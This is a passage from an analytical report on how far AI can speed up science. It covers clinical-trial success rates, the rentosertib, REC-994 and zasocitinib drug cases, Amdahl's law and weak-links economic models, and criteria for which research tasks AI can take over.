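The rougher FDA pass rates mentioned earlier (70%, 33% and 25% to 30%) come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients. With 27.5% for Phase 3, the share of drugs that get through all three phases is:

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 0.064

That is about 6%. Now suppose that AI designed molecules so well that 90% of them passed Phase 1:

0.90 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 0.082

Adding 20 percentage points to the Phase 1 success rate would raise the total success rate only to about 8%. Even if every drug passed Phase 1, the total would be 9%. Adding the 20 points to the Phase 2 rate instead would raise it to about 10%.

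Both sources put the Phase 2 pass rate at about a third, but they disagree about Phase 3, where Sertkaya and Berger's 66% is more than twice the FDA's figure. As a result, Phase 3 is the hardest phase to pass by the FDA's figures, while Phase 2 is the hardest by Sertkaya and Berger's. In Sertkaya and Berger's figures, respiratory drugs have the lowest Phase 2 pass rate, at 27.4%. Their rates come from published studies, while the FDA guide gives no source for its numbers.

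Phase 2 also usually exposes a mistake about the target, because it is normally the first test of whether acting on the target helps patients. A harmless drug that does nothing for the disease can pass Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, note that the wrong target often leads to failure in Phase 2, years after researchers chose it. If AI is better than people at choosing targets, Phase 2 results should be the first to show it.

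Stopping a bad drug in Phase 2 also saves the cost of Phase 3, which Sertkaya and Berger put at about $89 million, compared with $7 million for Phase 1. But Phase 2 trials are usually too small to prove a benefit, as the FDA guide points out, so a good result is only a reason to run a larger trial.

### How software proposed rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is the best test so far of AI in early drug discovery, because software proposed both its target and its structure. Untreated IPF patients live for a median of two to three years. The two main approved drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it.

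Ren and colleagues, most of whom work at Insilico, describe how a program called PandaOmics chose the target. It combined several methods for ranking genes by how promising they looked. Some used measurements of gene activity in lung tissue from patients. Others used networks of interacting proteins, or the text of scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. The top result was TNIK, a kinase (an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off).

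People narrowed the search by choosing the disease and telling the program to consider only kinases and related receptors, to favour targets that were new to the disease, and to require that a small molecule could act on them. TNIK ranked first among the candidates that met these conditions.

The developers had tested PandaOmics by training its models on data published before a certain date and checking whether they could predict which targets drug companies took up later. This is a sensible way to test a ranking without waiting for clinical trials, but it measures how well the software predicts which targets companies choose, and most of the drugs they pursue fail.

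The target's novelty is also debatable. According to AIAIAI.FYI, a lead investigator said nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, but Ren and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies that connected it to several of the signalling pathways behind fibrosis. In one of those studies, a TNIK blocker countered a cell change involved in scarring, though in lung cancer cells. The new idea was to treat IPF by blocking TNIK.

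A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. It ran 30 generative models at once, each proposing chemical structures and sharing its scores with the others. The researchers specified that the molecule should bind in the pocket where TNIK holds ATP, the compound that kinases use to modify other proteins, and in a deeper cavity behind it that earlier TNIK blockers had not filled. They could specify these sites because other laboratories had already determined TNIK's shape by X-ray crystallography.

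The first compounds that laboratories made and tested bound tightly to TNIK but would have been poor drugs, because liver enzymes broke them down quickly and they barely dissolved in water. Further optimisation fixed these problems and produced rentosertib. In a test on 430 kinases, rentosertib blocked TNIK most strongly, but it also affected several others, some of which play a part in fibrosis. If it helps patients, blocking TNIK may not be the only reason.

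In mice with scarred lungs, the lowest dose reduced the scarred area by more than half compared with untreated mice, and higher doses reduced it by more than three quarters. The mice's breathing improved about as much as it did with nintedanib. These results justified a trial, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that earlier targets for IPF had not led to effective treatments.

### Eighteen months to a candidate

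Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug for the final safety tests in animals. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review from October 2026, puts the industry's usual time at three to five years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, also reports the 18 months, along with a cost of only about $150,000, but warns that both figures come from the industry.

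The advantage looks smaller at the start of human testing. Insilico says it reached that point after 30 months, and Sertkaya and Berger's average for the whole non-clinical stage is 31 months. The comparison is imperfect because Sertkaya and Berger describe the stage as starting when chemists make the compound, but also say it includes the search for a target. If their average leaves out some of that search, Insilico's advantage was more than one month.

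The first human tests went well. The main Phase 1 trial, in New Zealand, enrolled 78 healthy volunteers, and a second trial in China gave similar results. The side effects that researchers attributed to the drug were mild and were gone by the end of the trials.

### Seventy-one patients over 12 weeks

Insilico published its Phase 2a trial of rentosertib in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025 and described the design and main results in *AI Meets IPF*, on Springer Nature Communities. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to four groups. Three groups of 18 took 30 mg of rentosertib once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the other 17 patients took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. About half of the patients also took nintedanib or pirfenidone.

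The trial measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The table shows the average change after 12 weeks and its 95% confidence interval.

| Group | Change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

An increase is encouraging because lung capacity normally falls in this disease. The gap between the two groups is 118.7 mL, and *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that patients would notice at about 80 mL. But the gap is more uncertain than either group's average. If we treat the groups as independent, the interval for the gap is roughly −10 to +250 mL, so the trial can't rule out that the drug made no difference.

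Some accounts of the trial misstate what the 98.4 mL figure measures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls it a statistically significant improvement "versus placebo", but it is the change from the patients' own starting point. Lung capacity is also hard to measure consistently. In two patients, the readings at screening and at the start of treatment differed by more than 600 mL, several times the effect the trial was designed to detect.

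An exploratory analysis of blood tests gave some independent support for the idea that the drug was reducing scarring. The level of COL1A1, a protein in scar tissue, fell most in the 60 mg group, and patients with larger drops tended to gain more lung capacity. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, but patients on 60 mg reported less trouble with coughing.

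Insilico reports that rates of side effects were similar in all four groups, that few were serious, and that they cleared up when patients stopped the drug. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rarer side effects. Liver problems could matter more in a longer trial, since patients with a chronic disease would take the drug for years.

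### The Phase 3 trial

The trial that began in September 2026 addresses the main weaknesses of the earlier one. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and give them either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. It will mainly measure how fast their lung capacity declines over that period, and will also compare how long patients go before their disease gets worse.

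According to AIAIAI.FYI, the registry's estimated date for the main results is October 2029. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well. Approval in the United States may require more evidence because, according to the FDA guide, companies should have data from two large, controlled trials before they apply. A separate Phase 2a trial in the United States has a planned enrolment of 60 patients.

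Insilico Medicine calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Generate Biomedicines, which uses AI to design proteins, could dispute that. Its asthma antibody GB-0895 entered Phase 3 in January 2026, with two trials of 786 people each. Generate says it "optimized" the antibody with AI, so whether Insilico's claim holds depends on how much of a drug AI must design for it to count.

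### REC-994 and the images of diseased cells

REC-994, a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, went through a similar process with a worse outcome. In this disease, clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. No drug is approved to treat it. Some patients inherit the disease through a fault in one of three genes, including CCM2.

The project grew out of a search for existing drugs that might treat the disease, described in *Strategy for identifying repurposed drugs for the treatment of cerebral cavernous malformation* (2015). Chris Gibson, who led the search, began the work as a graduate student and later ran the company Recursion. The review *Bringing CCM into a dish* explains that the researchers switched off CCM2 in human cells from the lining of small blood vessels in the skin. The cells then lost some of their connections to neighbouring cells and formed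 thick internal fibres. Both changes are visible under a microscope, so the team could treat the cells with many drugs and use software to find images in which the cells looked healthy again.

Drugs that passed this test went through three more. The researchers measured whether a layer of the cells formed a better barrier, whether blood vessels in the skin of mice without the gene leaked less, and whether MRI scans of the mice improved. Two candidates passed, vitamin D3 and tempol, and Recursion developed tempol as REC-994.

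REC-994 passed Phase 1 in 2020. In Phase 2, 62 patients took 400 mg a day, 200 mg a day or a placebo. Recursion (2025) presented the results after 12 months:

| | 400 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with scans at 12 months | 20 | 18 |
| Share whose lesions had shrunk | 50% | 28% |
| Average change in lesion volume | −457 mm³ | +53 mm³ |

Recursion described these as promising signs. But the p-value for the 400 mg group was 0.449, so a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 45% of the time. The 200 mg dose did no better than the placebo. On a disability scale, patients on 400 mg tended to improve or stay stable, but more of them had started with severe disability, so they had more room to improve. The groups did not differ on most other ratings by patients and doctors. BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease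 Therapy* pointed this out when the first results were released.

Most patients then continued in an extension of the trial, in which those on the placebo switched to 400 mg. If the drug worked, these patients should have started to improve. According to Recursion's statement in *Recursion’s REC-994* (Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, 2025), they did not, and the earlier trends in the other groups also faded. The scans and the patients' ability to function looked much as they would have without treatment. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

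The image analysis succeeded in finding a drug that made damaged cells look healthy. The failure arose because the drug's effect on the cells' appearance did not predict its effect on patients' health. The tests in mice, which had also pointed to the drug, were only a proxy for patients' health too. These proxies may have been misleading because the researchers studied cells and mice soon after removing a gene, whereas patients had lesions that might have been developing for years. More accurate software for reading the images could not have corrected for that.

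The drug may still reach patients. In May 2026, Recursion licensed it to the patients' organisation, the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation. The Alliance's *REC-994 Assets Transferred* says the group will search the trial's data and samples for patients who did respond, and test the drug in combination with others.

Another recent failure involved a target that AI had identified. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

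### Zasocitinib and the label "AI-discovered"

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. It blocks an immune protein called TYK2. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA is giving the application a priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Europe's regulator is also reviewing the application.

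These results are far stronger than rentosertib's, and approval would probably bring headlines about the first AI-discovered drug. Nimbus has doubts about that description. It assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind. According to AIAIAI.FYI, in comments to PharmaVoice, Peter Tummino, the company's head of research and development, declined to call a molecule from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug".

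The stronger argument is against the label, because TYK2 was already a well-known target. Nimbus therefore faced much less risk that its drug would act on the wrong protein, a mistake that often makes drugs fail in Phase 2. The label can still be defended, since machine learning helped to choose the molecule and no rule sets how much it has to contribute. Approval of zasocitinib would be good evidence that computers can help to design an effective molecule, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI can find new targets.

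### Isomorphic Labs

Google DeepMind spun out Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn advances such as AlphaFold into medicines, and Demis Hassabis runs it. On 17 November 2026, the company announced that it had raised $5 billion, six months after a $2.1 billion round. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) puts the company's total funding at more than $7.7 billion and its value at about $50 billion. It has not yet started a clinical trial.

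Isomorphic's software predicts the shapes of proteins and how, and how tightly, drug molecules attach to them. It also looks for new places on a protein where a drug could bind. The company reports positive laboratory results for its own projects in cancer and immune disease and for its partners, which include Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Eli Lilly. According to Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, the new money is meant to help the company move from building models to bringing medicines to the clinic.

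Five years without a trial does not by itself mean the company has failed, because it has had to build its software as well as look for drugs. But there are no clinical results to judge the software by, so the size of the investment reflects what investors expect from it. The release of AlphaFold's predictions had not led to a detectable rise in early drug testing on the newly predicted proteins either.

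### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

The best-known comparison, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), counted the trial results of drugs from companies that specialise in AI.

| | AI-derived drugs that succeeded | Success rate | FDA's rough rate for all drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 70% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 33% |

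The favourable interpretation is that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, so more drugs would be approved even with average Phase 2 results. If the Phase 1 and Phase 2 success rates held and the Phase 3 rate stayed the same, about 10% of AI-derived drugs would get through all three phases instead of 6%.

On a sceptical reading, the advantage of AI-derived drugs is in Phase 1, which matters less than Phase 2. Four successes out of ten in Phase 2 are compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 69%, so AI-derived drugs could be worse than average in that phase or twice as good. The Phase 1 figure is more precise, but its range of about 69% to 96% still just includes the FDA's 70%. Bilodeau similarly wrote in July 2026 that few AI drugs have reached trials and that their early advantage may not last.

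The drugs being compared may also not be similar. A company that repurposes a compound already known to be safe, or picks a well-studied target, has a better chance in the early phases whether or not it uses AI. There are also so few drugs that including or excluding zasocitinib would noticeably change the result.

The number of trials counted as successful also depends on how success is defined. The Phase 2 trial of REC-994 mainly tested safety, and it met that goal. Counting every trial that met its main goal as a success would therefore include REC-994, which Recursion later abandoned because it did not help patients. Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial also mainly tested safety.

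Phase 3 results would be more decisive, but they will arrive slowly. After the decision on zasocitinib, the next results will probably be for GB-0895, expected in late 2028 or early 2029 according to the registry, and then for rentosertib.

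## How much a faster stage speeds up the whole

Speeding up one stage can save no more time than that stage used to take. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect on the whole:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is improved, and k is how many times faster that part becomes.

If a project takes 12 years and AI makes the first four years of work ten times faster, those four years shrink to 0.4 and the other eight stay the same. The project then takes 8.4 years, which makes it 1.43 times as fast. Even if the early work took no time, eight years would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.5 times.

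| Change to the 12-year project | New length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| First four years 10 times faster | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| First four years 100 times faster | 8.04 years | 1.49 |
| Last eight years twice as fast | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Everything twice as fast | 6 years | 2 |

Once the early work is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves almost no additional time. Doubling the speed of the later work saves as much time as eliminating the early work. The whole project can go ten times faster only if the work being sped up took at least 90% of the original time.

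In Sertkaya and Berger's averages for drug development, the non-clinical stage takes 31 of the 147 months if the stages run one after another. Reducing that time to zero would make the whole process only about 1.27 times as fast.

### When every stage has to succeed

If failures are independent, the success rates of a project's stages multiply. A project that has seven stages and passes each one 90% of the time gets through all seven 48% of the time (0.9^7). Making one stage perfect raises this to 53%. To succeed 90% of the time overall, the project would need a pass rate of about 98.5% at every stage.

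Failures at different stages may not be independent. If the same badly chosen projects fail at several stages, as many as 90% of projects could get through. Failures can also fall on different projects. For example, a cautious hypothesis is more likely than a bold one to survive testing but less likely to be new. If no project failed at more than one stage, each of the seven stages would eliminate a different 10% of the projects, and only 30% would succeed.

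How the 90% was measured also matters. Trial pass rates count only drugs that passed the previous phase, so they can be multiplied together. A rate measured on one stage alone, with correct inputs, may be too high for the same stage in a chain, as the oracle test on the fruit-fly analysis showed. A later stage can also catch an earlier mistake, which would make the chain more reliable than the separate rates suggest.

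When the productivities of stages multiply, improving one stage can raise the total more than it would under Amdahl's law. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, model scientific productivity as the product of productivity in four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. In this model, doubling productivity in any one stage doubles the total. But if a stage's productivity is the share of projects that pass it, that share can't exceed 100%. Improving a stage that already passes 90% of projects can therefore raise the total by at most about 11%, while improving one that passes a third of them could triple it.

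### The weak-links model

Economists use a more general version of Amdahl's arithmetic called the weak-links model. An early form was the O-ring theory, in which one bad part can ruin a product however good the others are. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

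Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to research. The model treats research as a large set of tasks and combines their outputs in a kind of average that depends most on the least productive ones. For a short list of tasks, it looks like this:

R = (w₁x₁^θ + w₂x₂^θ + … + wₙxₙ^θ)^(1/θ)

R is the rate of progress, each x is the output of one task, and the weights w add up to 1. The number θ sets how strongly low-output tasks limit overall progress. At θ = 1, R is the weighted average of the outputs, and no task is a bottleneck. As θ falls below zero, low outputs count for more, until R equals the lowest output.

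Amdahl's law is the case θ = −1. Give the tasks that AI speeds up a weight of p and an output of k, and the others a weight of 1 − p and an output of 1. The formula becomes:

R = ((1 − p) × 1^(−1) + p × k^(−1))^(−1) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Jones then adds a budget, which a laboratory can move between tasks. Suppose a third of it goes on machines, about the share of research spending that doesn't go on labour, and those machines become infinitely productive. By Amdahl's law, progress would become 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also no longer has to spend anything on the machines' tasks, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on the others. The two effects multiply, so progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

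The second effect occurs only if money can speed up the remaining tasks. A lab can use money to hire more technicians, but not to get the results of a 52-week trial in 30 weeks.

The table shows the limits that Jones calculates with θ = −1 and a third of the budget on machines.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 |
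| Everything machines do now | 2.25 |
| That, plus 25% of what people do now | 4 |
| That, plus 90% of what people do now | 225 |

How many tasks AI can do therefore matters far more than how well it does a few of them. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over roughly half of the tasks that people now do in research, however good it is at the rest. The higher figures also assume that microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings become infinitely productive, which better AI alone would not make them.

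The evidence for θ = −1 is indirect. Ahmadpoor and Jones earlier estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1, but they looked at differences between people in a team, not between machines. Jones also argues that a computer takes a minute to do a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold is another of Jones's examples of a huge gain on a narrow task, and Hill and Stein's finding that the count of new protein structures stayed flat is consistent with his argument.

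The limits also vary by field. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but to have much less effect where experiments are a large share of the work, as in drug development.

### From research to the economy

Faster research in one field doesn't raise living standards at the same rate, because the economy has weak links of its own. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much these would slow growth. (This Jones is Charles, of Stanford.) They replace θ with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by:

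(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 1/2 (θ = −1), this is 1/(1 − s), the limit in Amdahl's law. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at this σ, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1%.

They also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would rise by about 19% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5, but more than triple at σ = 0.75. The low values have some support. Computing power became vastly cheaper after 2000, but the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3%. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

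In a second model, AI also automates research. New ideas then lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. Jones and Tonetti run it under two assumptions:

- If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth.
- If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

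These results are preliminary. Charles Jones (2026), in his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raised the 2040 figure in the fast case to 13%. The historical data are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks were automated in each decade. From its answers, they calculated that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

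Even a modest acceleration has a large effect over time. Benjamin Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a factor of 1.44, would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years, rather than about 15 times.

### Ways around a slow stage

Amdahl's law is about how long a project takes, but a better early stage can also supply better candidates to the later ones. Suppose that one in ten candidates survives the last eight years of the 12-year project. If AI chose better candidates and two in ten survived, the same laboratories and clinics would produce twice as many successes, even if no project finished sooner. This is the best argument for using AI at the start of drug development, although Phase 2 results don't yet show whether AI picks better targets.

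Research teams can also redesign stages or drop them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of automation in firms in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a single chain. The gain depends on how many steps suit AI and whether those steps are next to each other. If they alternate with steps people do, someone has to prepare the input and inspect the output for each AI step. In mathematics, a Lean proof already removes much of the work of checking an argument line by line. But a stage that exists to catch errors, such as a safety trial, can't be dropped without some other way of catching them.

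Running many projects at once is another way around the limit. A laboratory with ten 12-year projects under way can produce ten times as many findings as a laboratory with one, though each still takes 12 years. This works best when attempts are cheap and don't compete for anything scarce, as when OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems. Clinical trials compete for patients, and a rare disease may have only enough patients for a few trials.

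The most far-reaching reply is that general-purpose agents may improve nearly every stage together, which would remove the slow stages that limit the overall speedup under Amdahl's law. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several such changes to Jones and Tonetti's model. AI could act as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, make people more productive at the tasks they still do, and improve itself. Companies would also have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model new ideas help all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey has not built these changes into a working model, so it isn't clear how much they would add.

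Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) adds dates to this reply, forecasting that AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. After 2030, the weak links would mostly be things like energy. The blogger accepts that weak links limit growth and disputes only how long people will remain one of them. The forecast relies heavily on METR's time horizons and assumes that physical work will follow the same trend as software.

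### Forecasts of overall acceleration

The most optimistic forecasts come from people who run AI companies. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl quote three such forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in 2024 that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years once AI is powerful enough. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the time needed to design a drug might fall from an average of ten years to months or even weeks. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects that by 2035 anyone will be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025.

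People who forecast a large acceleration mainly argue that intelligence will become abundant. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI genius working in parallel, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he also asks what else would then limit progress. Benjamin Jones calculates that these copies could deliver Amodei's roughly tenfold acceleration only if they could do at least about half of the research tasks people do now. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl say that such forecasts also help companies raise money.

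Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.55% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times as much.

Acemoglu counted the savings from automating or assisting existing tasks and left out any change to science itself. In a passage quoted in an earlier draft of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's chapter, he mentions protein folding and new crystals as signs of what AI might do, but thinks large-scale advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. That forecast already looks wrong for mathematics, but it could still be roughly right about the economy, because a proof may take decades to affect output, and drugs and materials have to get through slower stages.

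The historical record is a reason for caution. Conversable Economist points out that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electrification, antibiotics and the internet did not lastingly change the rate, though growth might have slowed without them. One reason, according to Charles Jones, is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Agents have now begun to make some of those decisions, which earlier technologies could not do, so the historical record is a weaker guide to their effects than it would be to those of a faster calculator.

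### Institutions and incentives as the bottleneck

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), published on their site AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the slowest parts of science are social. They write that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

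They think the bottleneck is scientists' limited attention, together with careers that depend on publishing often. A researcher can read only so many papers, so unusual ideas are easier to miss when more papers are published. Universities find it easier to count papers than to judge understanding, which rewards safe work. AI worsens both problems if it mainly makes papers easier to write.

The evidence that research yields less per researcher than it used to is fairly strong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one study that found this pattern in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine. In another, scientists rated recent Nobel-winning discoveries as about equal in importance to much older ones, despite the huge growth in funding and staff. It is harder to show that institutions are the cause, because the remaining problems may be more difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor think that difficulty can explain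 only part of the slowdown.

There is more direct evidence that output can grow without progress. Misuse of machine learning led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no clinically useful tool. Most of this work predates research agents, which could add to such errors or help find them.

Channing and Ghosh (2025) make a related argument about data, computing and collaboration in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*. In one of their examples, researchers spent 329.5 hours over six months making nine files of cancer-imaging data compatible, and found only 41 fields shared by three or more files. Channing and Ghosh blame a system that gives scientists little credit for preparing data that others can use. In a survey they cite, data scientists spent about 45% of their time preparing data. By Amdahl's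 law, eliminating that work would make them at most 1.8 times as fast.

Access to computing is also uneven. Channing and Ghosh report that AI researchers in Africa wait six days for a round of results that takes 30 minutes in G7 countries, an almost 300-fold difference. Money for computers would close that gap, but a better algorithm would not.

Channing and Ghosh's best evidence that institutions can speed up science is CASP, the protein-prediction contest, which gave the field one clear problem and a fair test. But they give examples and don't measure how much of the delay has social causes. Some of the obstacles they describe are partly technical. For example, an agent that could reliably match up data files would save most of those 329.5 hours, even if universities didn't change how they reward their staff.

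Scarce attention is harder to automate away. OpenAI still relied on outside experts to make sense of its October 2026 mathematics manuscripts.

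## How to tell which scientific tasks AI can take over

The stages that AI can't speed up limit how fast a whole project can go, so it helps to know in advance which stages those are likely to be. Several researchers have suggested signs that help identify them.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says he looks for three features in a scientific problem. It should involve "a massive combinatorial space", meaning too many possible answers to try one by one. It should have a clear objective to minimise or maximise. It should also have enough data to learn from or a simulator that can generate more, ideally both. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, his colleague Kohli (2026) lists nearly the same features for protein folding: a vast search space, a measurable goal and plenty of training data.

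A huge number of possible answers mainly shows that AI would be useful for a task. Hassabis estimates that an average protein could in principle take about 10^300 shapes, so a program that has learned which shapes are plausible has an enormous advantage over one that tries them all. Whether AI can do the task depends more on the objective and the data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that relies on the objective in particular. The system repeatedly rewrites scientific software to raise a quality score, and the paper calls the problems the system can work on "scorable tasks".

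These criteria leave out how long it takes to learn whether an answer is right. Zitnik (2026) and four co-authors focus on this in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check each candidate immediately and at almost no cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of them and keep the best. In biomedicine, they write, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". For example, if a drug does nothing in a dish, it may act on the wrong target, or the dose may have been too low.

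Materials science lies in between. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a quantum-mechanical calculation on a crystal takes hours and gives only a proxy for its stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

### Oxygen and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, divide research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". The easy problem is to optimise for a goal that someone has already stated. It may take years of engineering, but everyone knows from the start what would count as a better answer. The hard problem is to state the goal, which means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it must respect. Scientists often revise both as they learn more.

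Their main example is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a metal gave off a substance called phlogiston when they heated it, leaving a powder called calx. But lead gained weight as it turned into calx, which was hard to explain if something had left it. In 1986, Rose and Langley presented STAHLp, a program that "discovered" oxygen from two statements:

- Mercury consists of calx of mercury and phlogiston.
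- Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

Substituting the first statement into the second implies that the calx consists of itself, phlogiston and the gas, which is impossible. STAHLp searched for the revision that would change its other beliefs least. It added the gas, oxygen, to the mercury in the first statement, so that metal and gas together produce calx.

Rose and Langley had already done the hard part for the program by picking two facts out of a mass of inconsistent observations and writing them in a form that allowed a gas to be an ingredient like any other. Before Antoine Lavoisier, most chemists in continental Europe thought air could not combine with anything, and they did not routinely measure it. There was no equation to solve until Lavoisier decided that air had to be included and that the weights before and after a reaction had to balance.

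Battleday and Gershman concluded in 2024 that so far only humans could solve the hard problem, though they called The AI Scientist arguably the first artificial scientist to address it. That conclusion is now too sweeping, since Robin later chose its own proxy for an eye disease. The distinction is still useful, because a system can be excellent at reaching a stated goal but bad at choosing one.

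### Six questions

Together, these criteria suggest six questions to ask about a task. The combination is original to this report, and nobody has tested how well it predicts what AI can do.

- Can people fix the output in advance? They can for a mask around each cell, but not for "an explanation of the result".
- Can a program score the output without expert judgement? Experts may have supplied the right answers beforehand, as they did for cell images.
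- Is scoring fast and cheap? A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of scores.
- Does the score track what the next stage needs?
- Do the data cover the cases that will come up in use?
- Can the question stay fixed while the work goes on?

The table applies them to the seven cases.

| Case | Output fixed in advance | Score needs no expert | Scoring fast and cheap | Score tracks next stage | Data cover real use | Question stays fixed |
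|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining cells | Yes | Yes, given hand-drawn masks | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Predicting protein shapes | Yes | Yes, given measured structures | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Analysing the fly videos | Yes | At some stages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making new compounds at A-Lab | Yes | No | Fairly | No | No | Yes |
| Writing machine-learning papers | Only the format | No | For the experiments | Partly | Partly | No |
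| Proving stated theorems | Yes | Yes, once in Lean | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Taking a drug to patients | Yes | No | No | Only in late trials | No | Not always |

AI succeeded early at protein prediction, which does well on all of these criteria. It has so far contributed mainly to the first stage of drug development, which does badly on almost all of them. The pattern is less clear for tasks that fall between these two.

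### Where the answers mislead

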